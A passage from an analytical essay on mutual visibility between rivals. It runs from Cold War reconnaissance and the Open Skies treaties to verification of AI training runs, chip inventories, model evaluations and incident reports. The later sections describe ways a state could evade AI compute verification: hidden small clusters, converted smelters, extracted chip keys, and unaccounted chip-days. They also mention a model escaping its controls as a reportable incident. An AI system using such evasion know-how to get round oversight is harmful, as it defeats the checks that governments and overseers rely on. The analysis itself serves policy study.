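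Even in 1955 the effects would have been unequal, because the United States had more new targets to find. In the worked example, finding them could lower the American threshold for striking from 1/3 to 1/9. The Soviet Union would have learned little that changed its own prospects in a first strike, but it would have had more to lose from being struck. If that loss rose from 100 to 120, the Soviet threshold would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. Both countries would then have had more reason to strike in a crisis, unless warning and reassurance outweighed the change, which the Soviet government had little reason to assume.

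Coe and Vaynman do not discuss Open Skies, but the Soviet refusal fits their security requirement well, because the Soviet Union was a closed country with weak forces. A neutral body that reported only signs of an attack might have reduced Soviet exposure, though Iraq's experience shows why Moscow might not have trusted it.

The plan was also weak by the standard of their theory, in which a state accepts the risk of inspection in return for the benefits of a limit on arms. Eisenhower offered no such limit at first, so the Soviet Union would have accepted the risk for reassurance alone. This supports Khrushchev's complaint that inspection made sense only alongside disarmament. Even if Eisenhower had added limits, though, Khrushchev might still have found the exposure too great and refused the flights.

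The theory applies less well to the older goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access would always reveal cheating, but their model is about detecting new weapons, not finding bombs made before the inspectors arrived. Elimination would probably have failed even if inspection had endangered neither side.

Vaynman and Volpe help explain why future production looked easier to control. In September 1955 an American official wrote that inspectors of civilian nuclear plants would need "complete access to plants and full operational knowledge". Such access would be very intrusive, but the plants were few and separate from most military activity. Many countries accepted such inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but the treaty did not require them of the Soviet Union or the United States, so it is poor evidence of what either would have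 accepted in 1955.

Aircraft had the opposite problem, because inspectors could recognise a bomber easily, but bombers shared airfields, factories and supply lines with much of the rest of the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe would expect states to restrict where inspectors could go. The Americans proposed this from 1956 to 1958, with their test area and inspection zones, but all of those proposals failed. In 1990, NATO and the Soviet alliance agreed to inspections with limits on time and place, as part of a treaty that also capped the number of combat aircraft and armoured vehicles in Europe.

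## How did the two sides come to see each other's forces anyway?

By the time NATO and the Soviet alliance agreed to those inspections, the two superpowers had been photographing each other's bases without permission for decades. The Americans began with balloons, then used a spy plane and finally satellites. The Soviet Union flew its first successful photographic satellite in 1962, more than twenty years before inspection by consent began.

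### Balloons, aircraft and satellites

The balloon project, Genetrix, was under way before Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at Geneva. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the project dates the request for the department's help to 28 June 1955, three weeks before the proposal. Eisenhower approved the launches on 27 December, the same week Khrushchev publicly rejected Open Skies.

Crews in Norway, Scotland, West Germany and Turkey released the balloons, which carried automatic cameras and drifted east. They had launched 516 by the end of February 1956, according to *Giebelstadt, West Germany*, a reprinted CIA account. Only 31 produced usable photographs, though these covered more than a million square miles of the Soviet bloc and China. Soviet pilots shot down many of the others. The United States said it was studying the weather, but several governments protested, and the protests nearly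 ended the U-2 programme before the aircraft had flown a mission.

The U-2, which Eisenhower had approved in 1954, could go where its pilot chose. According to the CIA's own history, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the aircraft first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and immediately became the most important American source of intelligence on the country. The programme's managers wanted frequent flights, but Eisenhower doubted that entering Soviet airspace was wise or proper, and he allowed flights reluctantly. He had originally wanted foreign pilots so that the United States could more easily deny responsibility if an aircraft came down, but the CIA could not train enough of them.

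American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union only 24 times in almost four years, Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories and CIA documents. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because some of his officials hoped to negotiate arms control. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, and the Soviets captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Eisenhower then forbade any more flights over the country.

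The CIA had been developing a satellite called Corona since 1958. It took photographs on film, then dropped the film in a capsule with a parachute for an aircraft to catch in midair. Twelve missions failed and a thirteenth carried no film, according to *CORONA*, a history by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. The first completely successful mission launched on 18 August 1960 and returned its film the next day, the same day a Moscow court sentenced Powers to ten years' confinement. That mission photographed 1.65 million square miles, about a fifth of the Soviet Union's area, and produced more usable pictures of the country than all the U-2 flights combined.

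Corona's pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's. The early cameras could detect objects 35 to 40 feet across, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, so an analyst might make out a large bomber but not a truck. By 1972 the figure was 6 to 10 feet.

### The missing missiles

The first major use of the satellites was to correct American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that his country had set up mass production of these missiles. American intelligence agencies had watched the test flights but had found no missile bases in service, so they estimated how many missiles the Soviet leaders would probably want. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* gives the conclusions of their 1959 estimate, which the agencies approved in February 1960. The agencies expected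 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

The loss of the U-2 left them with even less evidence. The next estimate, in August 1960, contained 36 dissenting footnotes. Its forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 Soviet missiles, the figure the Army and Navy preferred, to the Air Force's 700. Bird and Bird point out that the highest figures came from the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, because it wanted more missiles and bombers of its own.

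In June 1961 the agencies cut their estimate for that summer to between 50 and 100 launchers. State Department records show that by 6 September intelligence officials thought this was probably still too high. The estimate of 21 September, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, made a "sharp downward revision".

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental launchers in 1961 | Air Force figure |
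|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| Later count | 4 | |

The analysts had to show that missiles were absent, which is harder than finding them. By September they had good coverage of a little more than half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put its missiles. A hypothetical example shows why even half was persuasive. Suppose the Soviet Union had 152 missiles ready to fire, in 19 complexes of eight launchers each, and each complex had an even chance of being in the half that the analysts could see. They should have found nine or ten complexes, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 1 in 26,000.

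The agencies had actually found five confirmed or possible complexes, and suggested that one, at Plesetsk, might be in operation. Two of the five were in places nobody had suspected. The example assumes that Soviet planners had not put most of their missiles in the other half of the country. The agencies kept the top of their range at 25 to allow for bases they had missed.

Analysts had other evidence besides photographs. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev's missile force hardly existed. Records from the test range showed that Soviet engineers were already testing a smaller missile to replace the clumsy first model. But Penkovsky might have been mistaken or lying, and the test records could not show how many of the older missiles were in service. Satellite photographs let analysts check both sources against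 what was on the ground.

The September estimate was less comforting for Western Europe. It confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them close enough to hit NATO countries. The agencies had believed that these missiles moved with their units, but the new evidence showed that most or all of them used fixed sites.

### Why Moscow tolerated satellites

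The Soviet Union had shot at American aircraft near its borders since 1950, but it let Corona satellites pass overhead, partly because it could not reach them. It did not test a weapon against satellites in orbit until 1968.

The law was also less clear, because governments agreed that a country owned the air above its territory but had no such rule for space. In October 1957 the Soviet Union itself had sent Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, over the United States and dozens of other countries without asking permission, and none had objected. At a summit in Paris two weeks after the loss of Powers's aircraft, Khrushchev told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that he objected to aeroplanes but did not mind satellites taking pictures.

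Two years later, in June 1962, his government was less tolerant and proposed that the United Nations declare intelligence-gathering by satellite unacceptable. It dropped the demand in 1963. By then it had its own photographic satellites, and a ban would have stopped it from using them to watch American bases and, before long, Chinese ones.

Satellites also caused less alarm and embarrassment than aircraft. Nobody could mistake a small satellite on a predictable orbit for a bomber, and it carried no pilot who could be put on trial in Moscow. The United States did not officially admit that it had photographic satellites until 1978, so the Soviet government could tolerate them without explaining to its own people why it had refused Open Skies.

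The Soviet Union may have held back from attacking satellites in 1960 simply because it could not shoot them down. That does not explain why it continued to hold back after 1968. A better explanation for the later period is that both countries had come to depend on satellites and each could retaliate against the other's satellites.

### The 1972 agreements

President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev as head of the Soviet Communist Party, made this practice law in Moscow on 26 May 1972. They signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement on missile launchers. Both texts relied on "national technical means" for verification. The phrase meant a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and it let both governments avoid mentioning spy satellites.

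Both agreements contained the same three rules:

- Each country would check the other's compliance by its own technical means, in keeping with international law.
- Neither would interfere with the other's technical means.
- Neither would deliberately conceal things in a way that impeded verification.

The third rule did not require either country to change its building practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. A new joint commission would discuss anything that looked suspicious. In 1973, for example, the Americans noticed unfamiliar silos under construction at Soviet missile bases and asked about them. The Soviet delegates replied that the silos were shelters for launch crews, and the Americans agreed after studying more evidence.

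The Interim Agreement stopped both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. It also limited the United States to 44 modern missile submarines and the Soviet Union to 62, and capped the number of launch tubes they carried.

The negotiators chose silos and submarines largely because satellites could count them. A silo begins as a large hole with roads, fences and construction equipment around it. It takes more than a year to build and cannot move afterwards. Satellites could not find submarines at sea, but they could count them in shipyards and ports, because each was more than 100 metres long.

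Satellites could photograph a silo from outside but could not count the warheads on the missile inside. The agreement capped launchers, which satellites could see, but not warheads, bombers or stored missiles. The two countries then competed on warheads instead. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 missiles that would once have carried one, adding 1,100 warheads without building a new launcher. The Soviet Union soon did the same on its larger missiles.

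### Twelve years of looking and building

Almost twelve years passed between the first successful Corona mission and the first limits on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental launchers in 1961 and more than 1,500 in 1972. The photographs recorded this growth as it happened. By October 1963, according to the State Department, American intelligence had found 18 missile complexes with about 220 launchers finished or under construction. The United States built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, and its nuclear stockpile grew from about 18,600 weapons in 1960 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

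Photographs prevented some waste. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that they alone were worth ten times the cost of the space programme, because the United States had been building things it did not need and harbouring needless fears. But the Americans kept building weapons after they knew they were far ahead, so fear based on ignorance cannot have been the only cause of the arms race.

Exposure may even have made the Soviet leaders build faster. The new estimate exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin. The columnist Joseph Alsop published the estimate's main finding four days after the agencies completed it, and in October 1961 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States could hit back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. The White House aide Carl Kaysen had already privately sent the President's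 military adviser a study of how a few dozen bombers might destroy most of the Soviet long-range force in a surprise attack. Kennedy did not adopt the idea, but the study shows that Khrushchev had some basis for fearing in 1955 that the West might be tempted to attack if it learned how weak he was.

In 1962 Khrushchev sent some of his many medium-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach American cities. He wanted to protect his Cuban ally, and probably also to find a quick remedy for a weakness that secret American photography had exposed. A U-2 photographed the sites in October, before all the missiles were ready. That gave Kennedy several days to consider his response, and he chose a blockade over an immediate air strike.

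Coe and Vaynman are right that the limits of 1972 depended on satellites, which made compliance possible to check. But satellites could already count silos in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union was still far behind. A freeze then would have written into law the inferiority that Open Skies had threatened to expose. By 1972 the Soviet Union had built enough launchers to reach rough equality, and had more of them than the United States, so it could accept a freeze.

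### Visibility by consent

In September 1986, the Soviet Union committed for the first time to admitting military inspectors to its territory, in an agreement that 35 states reached at Stockholm. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had sent the chief of his general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to tell the conference that Moscow would allow inspections.

The Stockholm agreement covered Europe as far as the Ural Mountains. A state had to announce any exercise with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks at least 42 days in advance, and invite observers to the largest ones. If another state suspected an unannounced exercise, it could demand an inspection. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours. They could inspect from the ground, the air or both for 48 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

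American officers made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The inspection system dealt better with the Soviet worry of 1955 about gathering armies than with the American worry about bombers. It would not have helped against missiles, but it gave inspectors an event to look for and a rule to compare it with, which the experts on surprise attack had lacked in 1958.

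President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in May 1989 and extended it to all members of both alliances. The Soviet government resisted again, and only the new Russian government agreed to open the whole country. In March 1992, twenty-four states signed the Open Skies Treaty, which differed from the 1955 plan in almost every detail. It came into force in January 2002.

| | Open Skies plan, 1955 | Open Skies Treaty, 1992 |
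|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and the Soviet Union | 34 states by 2019 |
| Flights | As many as each country wished | A yearly quota, with a right to make as many flights as a state had to accept |
| Cameras | No limit | No sharper than 30 centimetres, and on sale to all members |
| Photographs | Each country kept its own | Any member could buy copies at cost |
| Aircraft | The visitor's | The visitor's or the host's, as the host preferred |

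The limit on cameras was a compromise between reassurance and secrecy. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck but learns little about how the tank works. The host country could also search the aircraft before a flight, which addressed Senator Knowland's old fear of hidden bombs. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, although other members requested only two in 2005.

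Members had made 1,426 flights by early 2019, according to the Arms Control Association, more than 500 of them by the United States and its allies over Russia. By then, disputes had led to restrictions on the flights. Russia refused flights close to its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, which it treated as independent countries. It also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, after a Polish aircraft zigzagged across it in 2014 and disrupted air traffic. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and a missile-defence base in Alaska. In 2018 a dispute between Russia and Georgia prevented the members from agreeing on any regular flights.

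President Donald Trump's government cited Russian violations when it gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and the United States left on 22 November. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their photographs to Washington, and said it did not get a satisfactory answer. In June 2021, after President Joe Biden's government declined to rejoin, President Vladimir Putin signed the law on withdrawal (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). Russia left that December.

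The Open Skies Treaty is still in force in 2026, with 32 members, including Canada, Ukraine, Belarus and most of Europe. Russia, the country most of them want to watch, has left. It also left the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, along with its ban on interfering with satellites. Both countries still use satellites to watch each other, as they did before a treaty first banned such interference in 1972.

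### Did satellites make the flights redundant?

American critics of the Open Skies Treaty said the United States already had better pictures from its own satellites, and its allies could use those or buy commercial ones. The American aircraft were also old. In 2016 a cabin fire forced one crew to make an emergency landing, and in 2017 the United States failed to complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia.

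The Arms Control Association article, whose authors wanted to save the treaty, lists several advantages of flights over satellites. A country can calculate three or four days ahead when a satellite will pass over and move its equipment out of sight, but it had only 24 hours' notice of a flight plan. An aircraft could turn back for a second look. Smaller allies without satellites did not have to rely on Washington's account of what was happening. Because all members could have the same certified photographs, governments could show them in public without revealing what their secret satellites could do. The United States and its allies had used more than ten flights over Ukraine and Russia in this way by early 2014.

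Commercial satellites have weakened most of these arguments. Companies now photograph much of the world every day and sell the images to anyone. In late 2021 and early 2022, while Russia was leaving the treaty, they published pictures of Russian forces gathering around Ukraine. Everyone could see the troops, but several European governments still doubted that Putin would attack, and the warning did not stop him. More flights probably would not have changed either outcome, since the doubters did not know his intentions.

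The strongest remaining argument for the flights is that they require a government's consent, which satellites don't need. The government's officers must meet foreign officers, agree on a route and let them look. If a government stops doing this, it sends its neighbours a signal that satellites can't provide, although the signal is ambiguous, since Russia could blame its withdrawal on the American one. Routine contact also gave officers practice in settling small disputes, and the members settled several, including one over the altitude of flights above Chechnya.

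These benefits were modest, and the satellites had helped make them possible. By 1992 the United States had been photographing Russian bases from space for more than thirty years, so the flights would reveal little that was new. Russia therefore had far less to lose by consenting to them than Khrushchev did in 1955.

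## What could rival AI powers show each other about training runs and deployments?

An AI data centre is large and stays in one place, like the missile silos that satellites counted under the 1972 agreements. But its chips can be used to train a new model one month and to serve customers or analyse military photographs the next. A government that wanted to reassure a rival about its AI work would therefore have to show more than the outside of its buildings.

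A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and engineers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Deployment is the use of the finished model, whether by the public or only inside the laboratory that made it. Under mutual visibility, rival powers would learn about each other's training runs, deployments or incidents without limiting them. The table lists what they could show each other.

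| What a power could show | Who holds the information | How a rival could check it | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supply | Operators, power companies, permit offices | Satellites, public records, visits | Targets for attack or sabotage |
| Chip inventories | Chip makers, buyers, cloud companies | Factory and sales records, physical counts | The size of military computing |
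| Declared training runs | Laboratories, cloud companies | Activity logs, power meters, repeating parts of the run | Training methods and data |
| Attestations by the chips | Chip owners | Digital signatures, examination of the hardware | The rhythm of a laboratory's work |
| Test results before release | Laboratories, outside testers | Repeating the tests on the same model | Dangerous abilities and weak points |
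| Internal use of unreleased models | Laboratories | Resident evaluators, interviews, whistleblowers | Research plans and any lead over competitors |
| Incident reports | Laboratories, their staff, the victims | Comparing the accounts of all three | Security flaws that others could exploit |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the checking into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that the work a country has declared is what it says it is. They must also confirm that the country is not doing more, either in data centres they know about or in hidden ones. Drawing on interviews with 18 experts, the study described six layers of verification:

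- Security features inside AI chips would record what the chips had done.
- Devices on the cables between chips would copy the data that passed along them.
- Sensors would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
- Whistleblower programmes would let staff report violations in confidence.
- Inspectors would interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies would go on collecting what they could.

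Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, but a determined state could probably evade the chip features, cable devices and sensors until engineers have developed them much further. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews sooner, though their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Baker and colleagues count satellites only as a supplement to the six layers.

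### What satellites can see

Countries can use satellites to observe each other's sites without permission, and this works well for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but cooling them would take a row of cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have any cooling towers, so a row of them on such a small building would stand out.

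A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the test sample, but missed four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts.

A government trying to hide a site could do better, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter. Smelters have power lines similar in size to a data centre's, so a state could convert one without attracting attention.

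Outsiders have not located most AI chips, even where nobody is hiding them. By July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI had catalogued more than 60 very large AI data centres, including some still under construction, which together accounted for about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which maps more than 1,000 sites and puts the capacity at over 24 gigawatts.

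Emissions from a data centre's power plant can show whether the site is busy. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest operating data centre in the United States, which had about 770,000 chips in July 2026. Gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi power it. The researchers averaged two weeks of satellite measurements at a time, rotated each image so that the wind always blew the same way, and subtracted the pollution already there before the turbines arrived. They first detected a plume in December 2025. Emissions then rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that the operator was not yet running all of them.

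This worked because the turbines polluted heavily. After February they emitted about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, 19 times the rate in the permit for the permanent plant. At the permitted rate, the researchers could not have detected them. A government could hide the same activity by using better filters or the public grid.

A site's power is also an unreliable guide to its computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated that the site had up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment but only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which uses nearly 1,000 megawatts. A rival who compared only the power would have estimated almost 30 per cent. Much of the difference probably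 comes from Huawei's chips, which do less work than Nvidia's for the same electricity.

If governments confirmed the locations of such sites, they would reveal little and provide little reassurance, because anyone can already buy pictures of them.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for data centres. Engineers are learning to spread one training run over several data centres, so a group of inconspicuous sites could replace a large one. Chips are also easier to track because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it to a data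 centre, and use cameras to check that it stayed there.

Chips made before the register began would pose a smaller version of the problem that made nuclear elimination unworkable in 1955. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million, or 5 per cent. Old chips become less useful as faster ones replace them, whereas a bomb hidden in 1955 could still have destroyed a city years later. But better training methods let developers do more with old chips, so the untraced million would not quickly become harmless.

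A chip could also help prove its location. Several servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This reveals only the region, which a government might accept more readily than a visit. But each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in its place.

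A complete inventory would reveal the total computing power available to a country, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies. A Chinese inventory might also expose chips that had reached the country despite American export controls.

### How long does a training run take?

Laws and draft treaties often set a threshold for training runs, and 10²⁶ operations is a common one. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips. At 40 per cent use, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips.

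| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 8 years | 289 days |

A cluster small enough to escape satellites would need most of a year or longer to reach the higher threshold, but one at the edge of detection could reach the lower threshold in a month. The missing million chips could do 10²⁶ operations in three days if someone gathered them in one place and connected them. Colossus 2 would take less than four days to do the same number of operations even if its chips were no faster than those in the example, so a monthly report could arrive weeks after a run had finished.

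### Why computation is a weak guide to capability

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that outsiders generally overestimated the computation needed to train Claude, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan's figure covers every stage of training, and many of the models used "considerably less", according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

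Outsiders' estimates of a training run can be wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who replied in that discussion, had guessed from prices and chip supplies that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the announcement he halved the number of chips and changed his guess about the length of the numbers they had worked with. Chips do more operations a second with shorter numbers, usually twice as many at half the length, but 4.4 times as many on a recent Nvidia design. An inspector who knew how many chips had run and for how long, but not the length of the numbers, could misjudge the size of the run by the same factor.

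Even an accurate total of the computation used in training would be a poor measure of what a model can do. Training methods improve, so a developer needs less computation each year for the same result. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold that initially covered every leading model would then miss new models that were just as capable.

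A model's capability also depends on how its developer divides the work between two stages of training. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149. A rival who watched only for long pretraining runs would have missed some of the progress. A finished model can also solve harder problems if its owner lets it compute for longer before answering, which requires no new training run.

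Some laboratories have begun to disclose pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published figures for 13 models in November 2026, and Anthropic followed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Other measures of capability did not speed up to match. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, while Anthropic used different data, so a rival could neither repeat OpenAI's measurement nor compare the two companies.

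凤凰网 reports that McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations could miss some capable models. His company had supported that threshold in a California law as a starting point, but since June it had recommended 10²⁵. He also said that laboratories usually keep their training compute totals secret from competitors and that publishing them had a downside.

The user backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10²⁶. If so, a very large run is still worth reporting. But a government looking for reassurance would be relying on the absence of such a run, which is weak evidence that a rival has no powerful new model.

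### Checking what a laboratory declares

Only the laboratory and the company that runs its data centre know what the chips were doing. To check a declared training run, inspectors would ask both for a log of the work and copies of the unfinished model saved along the way. They would pick short stretches at random, repeat the computation and compare the results. If 300 randomly chosen stretches all matched, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the log was false.

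Inspectors would also have to add up the chip-days, because an accurate log can still be incomplete. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its operator accounts for 90 per cent of their time over 90 days. The other 10 per cent is 900,000 chip-days, enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The operator could have hidden three runs of 10²⁵ operations in that gap, though not one of 10²⁶. Inspectors can narrow the gap with power meters, since idle chips use less electricity, but a cheat could run the chips inefficiently and claim that the declared work needed all of their time.

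To repeat the work, inspectors need the laboratory's code, data and model, which are its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating it in a data centre that both sides trust, and admit that this is "a tall order". The inspectors might suspect faked results if the laboratory's government built the computers, and the laboratory might suspect theft if the rival's government built them.

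Instead of handing over the data, a laboratory could use chips that record their own work. Each chip would produce a signed statement, called an attestation, confirming one fact, such as that a run had stayed below a threshold. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the country that designs the chips could hide a back door in them, and Chinese inspectors would have good reason to worry about this in an American chip. Older chips without the right security features might need replacing.

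Another method puts a separate secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a rival could check whether every model on the market matched a run that the devices had recorded. If they all did, a large secret run would be less likely. But the devices reveal nothing about data centres that don't have them, and a government training a model in secret would not put it on the market.

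### Test results, internal models and incidents

Test results deal more directly with what a model can do. Before releasing a model, a laboratory might report whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A rival would first want to know that the laboratory had tested the model it planned to release, not a weaker one. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed area that neither side can read, and inspectors could use this to confirm that the released model was the one tested. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a powerful state.

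Researchers also disagree about what the tests prove. The science is new, and a model that fails a test may pass it later with better tools or instructions. A rival could also learn from detailed results what the model could do for an attacker and where its defences were weak. To avoid this, two governments might agree to report only whether a model had passed, but that would mean little to a government that does not trust the test.

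Much of the important activity happens before release, when laboratories use unreleased models to write code and do research, including on the next model. Outsiders see almost none of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, and how well people oversee those systems. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff.

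METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent part of October 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was a guest with no models of its own to sell, and Anthropic wanted the visit to succeed, so an inspector from a rival state could hardly expect to publish or take home more.

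Incident reports would be easier to exchange, because they need no new hardware. A laboratory would tell the other side, for example, that a model had escaped its controls or helped a criminal. The rival could compare the report with what victims and staff said, and evaluators inside the laboratory could report incidents that managers would rather hide. But a country that reports few incidents may be careful, secretive or bad at noticing them, and the rival cannot easily tell which. A report sent quickly may also describe a flaw before anyone has repaired it. The two sides could reduce that danger by reporting the incident at once and sending the technical details later.

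### Why deployment is harder to observe

A large training run requires thousands of chips working closely together, usually for weeks. The resulting model is a file that its owner can copy. If training used 100,000 chips and each copy needs eight to run, the same chips could run 12,500 copies. But a single copy could run on eight chips in an office, using about 8 kilowatts. Satellites would not detect that. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers only for work that uses thousands of chips for months.

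Scher and Thiergart say deployment is difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. They suggest using tight security to keep the model inside a few data centres, which inspectors could then watch closely. This cannot work for models that anyone can download, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese releases. The developer does not know who is running them, so it cannot tell a rival government.

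Inside a data centre, inspectors would also have to look at how people used the model. For a popular model, that would expose the questions of millions of users, including ones about medical problems, business plans and government work, whereas a training run has only one owner. Checking a random sample would expose fewer users but would miss rare events. If inspectors checked 300 conversations and found them all harmless, they could conclude only that the harmful share was probably below 1 per cent. On a service with a billion conversations a day, up to 10 million could still be harmful, and a single one might help someone plan an attack.

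It is easier to show that a data centre is not training a large model than to show what its models are doing. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128 and allowing very little data to pass between groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's conversations, but they would not know whether the customers were students or military hackers.

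### Daley's case of declared runs

An agreement that Daley imagined in August 2026 combines most of these difficulties. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size on specified chips, and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop or shrink a run. National law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint office would compare these records with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the office could ask for limited access to the site.

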